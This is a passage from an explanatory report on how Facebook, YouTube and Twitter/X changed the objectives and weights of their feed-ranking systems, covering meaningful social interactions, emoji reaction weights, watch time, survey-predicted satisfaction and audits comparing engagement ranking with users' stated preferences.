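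In India the new objective reduced the number of daily users on Android phones. Facebook noticed this in April 2018, and by the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with "appropriate amounts of video". According to the note, Facebook added video because it was losing daily users, although Zuckerberg had singled out video as bad for well-being. There may still be a good case for treating countries differently. Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told Metz that people in Myanmar used Facebook more as a news service than to keep up with friends. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions".

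Publishers adapted to the new score or felt pressure to. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in the autumn of 2018 that the most divisive material was going viral. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher who looked into his complaint found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and then found the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers. This was only a correlation, and upsetting news may attract both clicks and negative comments whatever the ranking formula. Still, it means that a publisher gained little by keeping its comment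 section friendly.

Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half positive and half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have a motive to blame an algorithm for their own conduct. Hagey and Horwitz also cite Constella Intelligence, a risk-protection firm, which found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have raised tempers under any formula, so the increase doesn't establish that Facebook's change was responsible.

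Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions" and pointed out that partisan divisions in America had been growing since long before Facebook existed. That is true, but the internal researchers had made a narrower claim, that the formula gave publishers and parties a reason to be more negative. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to answering that claim, saying that any optimisation "gets exploited or taken advantage of" and that the integrity team existed to find and limit such cases. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI had not been a "sea change", because Facebook already used likes, comments and shares in ranking, and that the company had tested several versions before the launch.

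### The price of an angry face

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017 each reaction counted as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji took more effort and showed a stronger response. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, traced what happened to the angry reaction.

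Zuckerberg had once publicly encouraged users to click "angry" on posts they disliked. Users who did so were signalling that they wanted fewer such posts, but the formula would show them more. A Facebook employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could lead to spam and abuse. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news.

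Facebook reduced the weight of emoji reactions gradually, starting with a cut from five points to four for all of them in 2018. In 2019 staff proposed giving each emotion its own weight, but the company rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. One employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". Others had argued that anger is a core human emotion and may be essential to protest against corrupt regimes. In 2020, after research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook cut all the reactions to 1.5. That September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. It chose zero over 0.5 partly for public relations reasons. According to a July planning document quoted by Metz, staff had consulted the communications department about which figure was "more externally defendable".

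After Facebook changed the weight, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. This is the best evidence in the episode that a weight had been causing harm, because Facebook's data scientists observed the effect of changing it. The company gave up nothing by making this change, and could presumably have made it earlier.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline made a general decision about new features look like a decision to promote anger. Usage figures from a 2020 document partly support this objection. Each week, people used 429 million angry reactions, 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points each, "love" would have contributed about 55 billion points a week and "angry" about 2 billion, so Facebook had mostly been boosting affection. The angry reactions did damage because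 they were concentrated on a small set of posts, where they could make a large difference to the ranking.

Cutting the weight of the angry reaction also did not address angry comments. In the example above, suppose that all the reactions to the baby photo are "love", all those to the complaint are "angry", and a significant comment still earns 30 points. Under the September 2020 weights, the photo would score 1.10 and the complaint 1.52, so the complaint's lead would grow.

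### Reshares and Zuckerberg's condition

The integrity staff worried more about reshares than about emoji. Internal researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of *deep reshares*, which reach people who are not friends or followers of the original poster. Early tests showed that reducing the role of downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

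The integrity team wanted to extend it to other subjects. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, presented the idea to Zuckerberg. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that he was open to testing it but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had adopted MSI in the name of users' well-being, but by 2020 it was also a guardrail metric that limited what staff could do about harmful content. The angry-reaction change did not reduce activity, so it would have passed this test.

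A year after that memo, US senators asked Facebook how it judged its employees' work. Facebook (2021) replied in writing that the process did not depend on "any single goal or metric", and that it would not consider a team successful if its changes increased problematic content along with engagement. Stepanov's memo does not directly contradict this, since she described a decision about a launch, not staff evaluation. But the answer does not address changes that would improve the feed and lower engagement, a harder case on which Zuckerberg had already ruled.

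In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits. The integrity team had been making a similar argument for two years.

The way Facebook calculated the score undermined other corrections. Facebook could "demote" a post it suspected of being harmful by halving its score, which is usually enough to move it far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, while a few reached a billion and would still rank first after being halved. In 2020 Facebook also lowered the weight on reshares from 30 to 1.5 while keeping the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this backfired too,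 because it left provoking an argument as the surest way for a post to rank highly, though no available document from later in 2020 confirms this.

### The 2020 election experiments

If engagement ranking makes people angrier or more divided, removing it should make them less so. Academics and researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, tested this during the 2020 US presidential election. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes the designs. The researchers invited adult American users in August 2020 and changed the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers from 24 September to 23 December. Michael Wagner, the outside academic who monitored the collaboration, judged the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

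*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which one group saw a chronological feed and the other kept the usual ranking. The chronological group spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram. A Facebook employee had already written, in a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", that usage drops immediately wherever Facebook turns ranking off. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published the presentation in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

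On Facebook, the chronological feed cut exposure to uncivil posts by almost half, which supports the complaint that ranking favoured hostility. But it also raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Meta's ranking demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation, as Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* explains, and a chronological feed does not.

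The experiment in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) removed all reshared posts from one group's feeds. That group saw far less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and in the sample they also knew less about the news. Their time on Facebook fell by about 5%, from 73% above that of the average American user to 64% above. But they saw more uncivil content, so reshares can't have been the main source of incivility in the feed. Another experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced 23,377 users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third.

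None of the three experiments produced a detectable change in political polarisation. This counts against the strong claim that an individual's feed quickly makes that person more partisan. It is much weaker evidence against the slow effects that Facebook's critics have in mind. The smallest change in hostility between the parties that the experiments could detect was about 0.03 standard deviations. By one estimate, that hostility grew by 1.1 standard deviations over forty years in the United States, or slightly less than 0.03 a year. A feed could have caused all of that growth and still have had an effect too small to detect over a few months.

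The parties in Poland and Spain had complained that ranking changed what they posted. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that moving a few thousand Americans to a chronological feed, as Guess and colleagues did, gives no party a reason to change its tone, and that the volunteers still saw posts written for everyone else's ranked feed. The volunteers' friend lists were also products of ranking. "Is Ranking Good?" argues that because ranking hides dull acquaintances, it turns accepting a friend request from a sign of care into "I might conceivably care about something you share someday". A chronological feed may look worse to someone with hundreds of such friends than to someone who chose their friends knowing that every post would appear.

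The researchers also did not compare the chronological feed with the 2018 formula. By the time the experiment began, Facebook had reduced downstream MSI for civic and health posts and lowered the weight on reshares, and it was removing the angry reaction from the score that month. It made further changes after the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed during the experiment to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and that the original paper did not report them. Using a separate Meta dataset, they found that from 3 November the share of ranked-feed news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24%.

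Their criticism weakens the finding about untrustworthy content but doesn't overturn it. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less of that content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and had applied throughout the study, the ordinary ranked feed would still have contained about 22% less. But the changes could have affected only about the last seven of the thirteen weeks, so the true gap is probably between 22% and 40.9%. This estimate is rough, because the teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and a surge of election rumours may have affected the trend. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. If the emergency changes did cause the 24% drop, this also suggests that Facebook could reduce misinformation considerably when it chose to. Some employees said that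 the company later withdrew the measures for the sake of growth.

### What Meta ranks by now

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, says that the feed orders posts by what the user "will find most valuable and relevant". The system scores about 500 posts for relevance, drawn from friends, groups and pages the user follows. A separate system handles suggested posts from elsewhere.

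The predictions behind that score are mostly about behaviour. They include the chance that the user will scroll past a post, open it in full screen, look at who liked it, or follow a link and stay on the other site. Two concern how strongly the user intends to engage with friends and other connections, which was the stated purpose of MSI. Another estimates the chance of an explicit request, a click on "Show more" if the user were offered that option. Elsewhere on the page, Meta says it uses its predictions to find the content "you're most likely to engage with". It does not publish the weights. Users can open the "Following" tab for a chronological feed, but Facebook opens on the ranked one.

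## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to survey-predicted satisfaction

Until 2012, the software of YouTube, Google's video platform, favoured videos that attracted clicks, but many of those videos disappointed the people who clicked. That year YouTube made watch time its main measure, six years before Facebook decided that it had overvalued the time people spent on its platform. Watch time also turned out to have faults, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate what they had watched.

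### From views to hours

Cristos Goodrow, who led the work on recommendations, gives an example of the problem with optimising for clicks in a 2021 post on YouTube's blog. A tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match clicks on a video with a promising title and thumbnail, and finds somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. The next suggestion is another fan talking. By the time the viewer reaches the footage, the system has counted several views, mostly of videos the viewer didn't want.

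YouTube changed how it chose suggested videos in March 2012 and how it ranked search results in October, when it summed up the effect as "less clicking, more watching". In a post to creators that August, YouTube explained that the old system had rewarded clicks whether or not anyone kept watching. The new one favoured videos that would increase a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on whatever they watched next.

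Misleading thumbnails are a good reason to stop counting clicks, but not a reason to maximise watch time. YouTube could have rewarded videos that people watched to the end. Instead, it told creators not to bother shortening their videos so that more people would finish them, because it was optimising for longer sessions. YouTube's other reasons in the post were that more viewing meant more revenue for creators, and that it wanted to become "the most important media in more people's lives" at a time when households watched several hours of television a day. It also took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, which is the simplest form of the revealed-preference argument.

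Views fell by 20% at once, according to Goodrow. YouTube said total viewing time rose immediately, but Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that it had fallen, even though average viewing per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. Together, that rise and a 20% drop in views would mean about 7% less total viewing, though the figures may not cover the same weeks. Any fall was temporary, as Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* later put the growth in watch time at 50% a year.

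Managers also set an internal target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, according to *Measure What Matters* (2018) by John Doerr, a member of Google's board. In August 2012 people watched a little over 4 billion hours a month, or about 130 million a day, so viewing had to grow more than sevenfold.

### How the software learns expected watch time

To rank videos by watch time, the software has to predict it before the user clicks on anything. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the system YouTube built for this. It scored each video by a simple function of its expected watch time per impression, where an impression is one instance of YouTube suggesting the video to someone.

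The method adapts logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. Ordinarily the model would learn the odds of a click, which are the number of impressions with a click divided by the number without. YouTube's engineers instead gave each clicked impression a weight equal to the time the user then spent watching, and each unclicked impression a weight of 1, as *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* sets out. The model then learns a different ratio:

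odds = total watch time / number of impressions without a click

Most impressions don't lead to a click, so the bottom of this fraction is close to the total number of impressions, and the odds are close to the average watch time per impression. Here is the tennis example with invented numbers.

| | Fan talking, misleading title | Match footage |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
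| Average minutes watched per click | 0.5 | 5 |
| Total minutes watched | 50 | 200 |
| Learned odds | 50/900 = 0.056 | 200/960 = 0.208 |
| True minutes per impression | 0.050 | 0.200 |

The misleading video ranks far higher by clicks, but the footage scores nearly four times as much by watch time. The learned odds are too high in both columns, by 11% and 4%, and the error grows with the click rate.

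Clicks still matter under this objective, because people have to start a video before they can watch it. Tubefilter (2017), a trade publication for online video, told creators that a strong title and thumbnail remained the surest way to gain watch time. The misleading video would earn as much watch time as the footage if the fan in the bedroom could keep each visitor watching for two minutes.

### Several predictions in one score

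Goodrow admits that watch time was a misleading metric too. "Not all watchtime is equal", he writes, recalling nights when he stayed up watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Kleinberg and colleagues model this kind of overconsumption.

By 2019 YouTube was using a single neural network to make several predictions about each video. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) sorts these into engagement, which covers clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction, which covers likes, dismissals and user ratings. YouTube combined the predictions by "weighted multiplication" instead of the more common weighted sum, and engineers tuned the weights for good results on both engagement and satisfaction.

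Clicks and ratings may depend on different things, so a network that learns to predict both can do worse at each. The engineers therefore divided part of the network into eight smaller "experts" and weighted them differently for each prediction. In a live test, this raised a measure of watch time by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07% over a basic version. A conventional network of the same size raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%.

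YouTube also had to correct for the recommendation system's influence on its own training data. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of the list, so a model trained on clicks can overrate videos that were clicked because of their position. During training, a small separate component learned the effect of position, which the system then left out when scoring new videos. This increased engagement by 0.24%.

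Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, cites this paper as evidence that YouTube still put engagement ahead of people's well-being. The paper describes a compromise between engagement and satisfaction but doesn't publish the weights, so readers can't tell which mattered more. The live test doesn't show this either, because better predictions raised both measures. To learn what YouTube would give up for satisfaction, we would need to know what it did when a weight change raised one measure and lowered the other.

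### From a few stars to a rating for every video

In its survey, YouTube asks viewers to give one to five stars to a video they have watched. It asks those who give one or two stars why, and those who give four or five whether the video was, for example, inspirational or meaningful. YouTube counts time spent on a video as *valued watchtime* only if the viewer gives it four or five stars.

In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues give the fullest account of how answers like these enter a ranking. They all worked at Google, but they describe only "a large-scale industrial system" and never name YouTube. That system shows surveys uniformly to all users, asking each about an item from their recent history. Users answer only about 2% of the surveys.

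*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a video service that shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of views and gets responses to fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, which is less than one response per 10,000 views.

A model predicts the missing ratings, even for users who have never answered a survey. For each survey answer, the model's inputs describe the user (recent activity, favourite topics, location), the item (topic, age, popularity) and the context, such as the device and the time of day. Training adjusts the model until its predicted ratings are as close as possible to the real ones. YouTube holds back some answers from training and checks the predictions against them. The predicted rating then becomes part of the ranking score.

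Suppose YouTube must choose between a long compilation of celebrity feuds and a short lesson on baking bread. The user is equally likely to click on either. Kumthekar and colleagues don't spell out their formula, but a common way to multiply with weights is to raise each prediction to a power:

score = predicted minutes × (predicted chance of four or five stars)^w

Here w is the weight on satisfaction, and the numbers are invented.

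| | Feud compilation | Bread lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted minutes watched | 24 | 8 |
| Predicted chance of four or five stars | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Score with w = 0 (watch time only) | 24 | 8 |
| Score with w = 0.5 | 10.7 | 6.9 |
| Score with w = 1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |

With a weight of 1, the score is roughly the expected valued watchtime, and the lesson ranks first despite having a third of the compilation's watch time. With a weight of 0.5, the compilation still ranks well ahead. The order changes at about 0.83, so a company using a lower weight can truthfully say that it ranks by satisfaction and still put the regretted video first.

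YouTube also has a business reason to care about these ratings. Rachel Alves, a YouTube product manager, said in a presentation covered by Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work* that the company maximises long-term satisfaction "so viewers keep coming back". *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms said at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Other models did not, depending on the survey's wording and the definition of retention, and according to the paper there was no known clear public evidence either way.

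YouTube still uses the older proxies, clicks and watch time, alongside satisfaction. A help page for creators that was current in August 2026 groups YouTube's signals under appeal (whether people choose to watch), engagement (whether they stay) and satisfaction (whether they enjoyed the video). The page gives no weights and does not explain how YouTube now measures enjoyment.

### What the ratings leave out

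Christakopoulou and colleagues found in their own data that people who liked a video were more likely to answer a survey about it, so a model trained on the raw answers will tend to overestimate users' satisfaction. To correct for this, they predict how likely each person is to answer and give more weight to responses from people who are less likely to respond.

Suppose a platform sends 10,000 surveys to evening viewers, 80% of whom are satisfied, and 10,000 to late-night viewers, 40% of whom are satisfied. The true average is 60%. If 3% of the evening viewers and 1% of the late-night viewers answer, the platform receives 300 evening answers and 100 late-night ones, and 70% of the 400 answers are favourable. Counting each late-night answer three times brings the figure back to 60%.

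In a live test, the corrected model reduced unsatisfying viewing overall. The improvement was largest among people who rarely answered surveys, while those who answered most often had a slightly worse experience. But the model can correct only for differences recorded in the data. If disappointed late-night viewers are less likely to answer than contented ones, and nothing else in the data distinguishes them, the model will still overestimate how satisfied late-night viewers are. The engineers also capped the weights so that a few rare answers wouldn't dominate, which leaves some of the bias in place.

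Even if every viewer responded, ratings of individual videos would not measure viewing habits. A viewer might give five stars to each of a dozen videos and still wish they had stopped after the third. The 2026 Los Angeles verdict that named YouTube and Meta concerned habits of this kind rather than the quality of any one video. YouTube does run some broader surveys, including one that asks people to rate their experience that day and one from 2023 that asked whether their homepage had contained too many spoilers or too many "clickbait" videos. But a poor rating for a whole day is hard to use in ranking because it doesn't show which videos were responsible.

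Viewer surveys also leave out people who don't watch. Goodrow concedes that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, and that YouTube doesn't want to recommend them anyway. He also mentions the claim that orange juice can cure cancer, which may do more harm. A viewer who believes it might give the video five stars and pass the advice to a sick relative, whom YouTube will never survey.

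YouTube overrules the ratings in such cases. Human evaluators use published guidelines to judge whether videos are inaccurate, deceptive or potentially harmful, and doctors help with medical subjects. YouTube trains a model to imitate these judgements, and the ranking system demotes videos the model classes as "borderline". YouTube says that after it began doing this in 2019, American viewers spent 70% less time on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The company supplies both the figure and the definition of "borderline", so outsiders can't easily check the figure.

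Demoting videos does not necessarily reduce watch time. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Goodrow adds that many advertisers avoid borderline videos, so YouTube loses a chance to earn money each time someone watches one. YouTube's commercial interest matched the public interest in these cases, so they are weak evidence of what it would do if the two conflicted.

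### Whether viewers' own controls work

Viewers can tell YouTube directly that they dislike a recommendation, without waiting for a survey. They can click "Dislike", "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", or delete a video from their watch history. Mozilla tested what YouTube does with this feedback.

In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's suggestions. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. In four groups, pressing the button secretly sent YouTube one of the four signals above. In the fifth, the button did nothing, and the sixth had no button. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 people took part, and 6,147 of them rejected at least one video.

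Mozilla then looked at whether YouTube went on to recommend videos similar to the rejected ones. Research assistants at Exeter University judged 44,434 pairs of videos, and a model trained on their judgements covered the rest. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of these unwanted recommendations that each signal prevented, among the pairs the assistants assessed:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
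|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

One participant removed a video about what happened to the bones of a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch. For months, YouTube kept recommending similar medical stories about gummy antacids, glow sticks and a swallowed fishbone.

In a statement reported in The Hill's *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations*, YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez replied that Mozilla had misunderstood the controls. She said they block particular videos or channels and deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, since that could create echo chambers. On this account, recommending another channel's video about a swallowed fishbone is not a failure. Mozilla acknowledged that one click may not justify suppressing a whole topic, and that what people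 watched afterwards might have led to similar suggestions. The echo-chamber argument makes sense for political opinions but is less convincing for medical mishaps. A person who clicks "Not interested" could reasonably expect it to cover more than one video.

Hernandez also pointed out that the volunteers were not typical users, and that YouTube's own surveys showed people were generally satisfied with their recommendations. Tubefilter (2022) added that Mozilla's browser competes with Google's. The objection about the volunteers is fair, since people who install a tool for studying YouTube's recommendations probably have complaints about them, but random assignment still allows a fair comparison between the buttons within this group. The survey objection is weaker because satisfied people are overrepresented among YouTube's respondents if they resemble those in Google's 2020 study, and because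 an average rating is little evidence of whether a button works for the people who press it.

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) simulated users with accounts programmed to watch 40 videos on one of four topics, such as the American political left or the alt-right. Each account then repeatedly tried one method of getting rid of the topic. "Not interested" was the least effective signal in Mozilla's study but the most effective here, removing 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage on average. None of the methods had much effect on the suggestions that appear beside a video while it plays.

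Differences in method could explain much of the gap between the two studies' results. The simulated users repeatedly reloaded the homepage, clicked "Not interested" whenever the topic appeared and did nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each and went on watching whatever they liked. They also saw many of their recommendations beside other videos, where Liu and colleagues found the buttons had little effect. A viewer who keeps rejecting a topic can probably clear it from the homepage, but an occasional click achieves much less.

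Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Among those who did, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5.

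## Twitter and X: ranking by engagement against ranking by what users say they value

YouTube includes predicted survey answers in its ranking score, but outsiders can't see the answers, so they can't check how well the ranking follows them. Researchers could run their own check on Twitter, which Elon Musk renamed X in July 2023. Users could choose between a feed ranked by predicted engagement and a chronological one, so researchers could collect both feeds for the same person and ask which posts that person wanted to see.

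Twitter's own randomised experiments had already shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. If behaviour reveals preference, they like that feed better. Smitha Milli, who led *Choosing the Right Weights*, and five colleagues asked users directly in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They pre-registered the study, publishing their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis in advance so that they could not pick the most striking results afterwards.

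### The audit of February 2023

The researchers recruited American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that opened the ranked timeline, temporarily hid it from the participant, and copied the first ten tweets. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. They left out advertisements. On average, between two and three of the ten tweets appeared in both timelines.

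Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order. For each one, they rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author seemed, and how strongly the tweet made them feel each emotion. If they considered the tweet political, they also placed it on a scale from "far left" to "far right", judged whether it expressed hostility towards people on the other side, and said whether it made them feel better or worse about the left and the right. Finally, they answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted to be shown tweets like this one when they used Twitter.

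Between 11 and 27 February 2023, 806 people completed the survey, some up to four times. The table shows how the ranked timeline differed from the chronological one in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers about the chronological timeline varied. If those answers roughly followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 would take an average timeline to about the 68th percentile. "Out-group" means the reader's political opponents, and "partisanship" means a tweet's distance from the political centre in either direction.

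| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 | |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 | |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | |
| Hostility towards the out-group | +0.24 | |
| Reader's feeling towards the out-group | −0.17 | |
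| Reader's feeling towards their own side | +0.08 | |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The researchers tested 26 outcomes, so one or two could have looked significant by chance. All the significant results remained significant under a stricter threshold that allows for this. Readers may also misjudge the tone of people they disagree with, so the researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 answer the same questions about the tweets, and its answers gave results in the same direction.

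The ranked timeline left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, reasoning that a platform that tests its rankings for their effect on retention would end up with one that puts people in a good mood.

The analysis counted every non-political tweet as having no partisanship and no hostility, so a timeline scores higher on both just by containing more political tweets. The anger result doesn't have this weakness, because it was largest when the researchers compared political tweets only with other political tweets.

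### Did users want the tweets they saw?

Taking all tweets together, users slightly preferred the ranked timeline. Taking political tweets alone, they preferred the chronological one, and by a wider margin. The two results are compatible because most people see a mixture. Suppose that "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and that a user's timelines look like this (the numbers are invented):

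| | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Political tweets: number and average rating | 2, rated 0.20 | 3, rated 0.08 |
| Other tweets: number and average rating | 8, rated 0.30 | 7, rated 0.40 |
| Average rating of all ten | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The ranking selects more political tweets, and worse ones, but its tweets on other subjects are better, enough to make the selection better overall.

The paper's discussion begins with the claim that the algorithm "does not cater to users' stated preferences". That is a fair description of the political tweets but too strong for the timeline as a whole. A defender of engagement ranking could reply that users got slightly more of what they wanted and spent longer on the platform, but couldn't easily explain the results for political tweets. If engagement were a good proxy for what people want, users should have preferred the political tweets the algorithm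 picked to the newest ones.

The ranked timeline showed angrier tweets than a chronological timeline from the same user's chosen accounts, so users' choice of whom to follow doesn't explain the extra anger either. Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but people who enjoy angry politics may follow angry accounts, and a ranking that merely passed along those accounts' tweets would produce the same pattern.

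### A timeline built from users' own ratings

The researchers also used the ratings to build a third timeline. They pooled the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated, put those marked "yes" first, then "indifferent", then "no", broke ties at random and kept the top ten. This part of the study was exploratory, with no hypothesis registered in advance.

Tweets in the timeline ranked by what users said they valued expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than tweets in the engagement-ranked timeline, and readers' own emotions differed in the same way. The tweets were also less partisan and less hostile. Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about either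 side did not differ significantly between the two timelines.

Suppose a left-leaning user is asked which of four political tweets she wants to see. She rejects a conservative's insult about liberals and a polite conservative argument about taxes. She accepts a polite liberal argument and a liberal's insult about conservatives. A timeline that follows her answers is calmer for her because nobody in it insults her side, but it is entirely liberal, and half of it is contempt for conservatives. Her answers give the platform no reason to drop the insult about conservatives, because the people it insults are not the ones being surveyed.

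Ranking by stated preference doesn't always favour the in-group. Agan and co-authors, whose study of Facebook the audit cites as a contrast, defined groups by race or religion instead of party. They found that engagement ranking increased the share of posts from people's own group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. Many people may scroll past posts from people of other races or religions without thinking and regret it when asked, but avoid political opponents deliberately. If so, asking people to reflect corrects only the first habit.

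Changing how ties are broken is a fairly simple partial remedy. Many tweets tie because there are only three possible answers. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random, the timeline contained far less hostility and no longer gave readers more content from their own side. The platform would then be adding its own judgement, but only where users had expressed no preference between two tweets.

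The third timeline illustrates what a platform could do but doesn't test it. Its tweets came from a pool of about twenty, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already picked. A platform could search thousands, and might find civil posts by opponents that users would welcome. However, the researchers knew what each user thought of each tweet, which a platform would have to predict. Nobody used this timeline, so the study can't show whether it would have reduced the time people spent on Twitter.

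The Twitter audit has other limits. It captured each timeline at a single moment, so it can't show whether the effects on readers' feelings lasted. Participants were people willing to install the extension, and they were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, against 33%) and more likely to be Democrats (56% against 43%). They also had to read and judge every tweet, while ordinary users scroll past many of them. As in the 2020 Facebook experiments, the ranking had probably already influenced whom people followed and what they wrote, which would have shaped the chronological timeline too, so the comparison may understate the ranking's total effect.

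The algorithm was also unusual at the time. On 14 February, during the study, Platformer reported that Musk had created a special system to show users all his tweets first. X has since replaced most of the weights and the model that predicts engagement.

### What X's published formula counts

Twitter first published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, a few weeks after the audit. It said that outsiders could now "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". They could see that a like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, pointed out that a reply counted as much as 75 retweets if the tweet's author responded to it. But the release did not include the trained models or the data behind the predictions.

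Money affected the ranking in the 2023 code, which multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for users who followed them and by 2 for those who didn't. Anyone could buy a checkmark with a subscription. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that these multipliers no longer operate in the code X released in 2025. But the ranking model still receives the author's verification status as an input, and nobody outside X can tell how much difference it makes.

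The 2025 release revealed less about weights than the one before it. It named 30 of them but set them all to zero, and X kept the real values in a private configuration. Bekavac and Mayer traced the feed backwards through about 615,000 lines of code, from the finished timeline to the components that supply it, and found 13 places where the working system depends on something X had left out. They could see which actions X predicted, and that Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI, labelled posts as spam or "low quality". They could not see which actions X rewarded or how posts were given those labels.

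Musk announced on 10 January 2026 that X would publish its new algorithm within a week and update it every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The code appeared on 20 January. The working weights followed on 13 August. Antipov gives the fullest list, to which the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author read the code with AI help, adds the weight on viewing time:

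| What X predicts the viewer will do | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copy the link to the post | 20 |
| Reply, quote it or send it in a direct message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Share it in another way | 2 |
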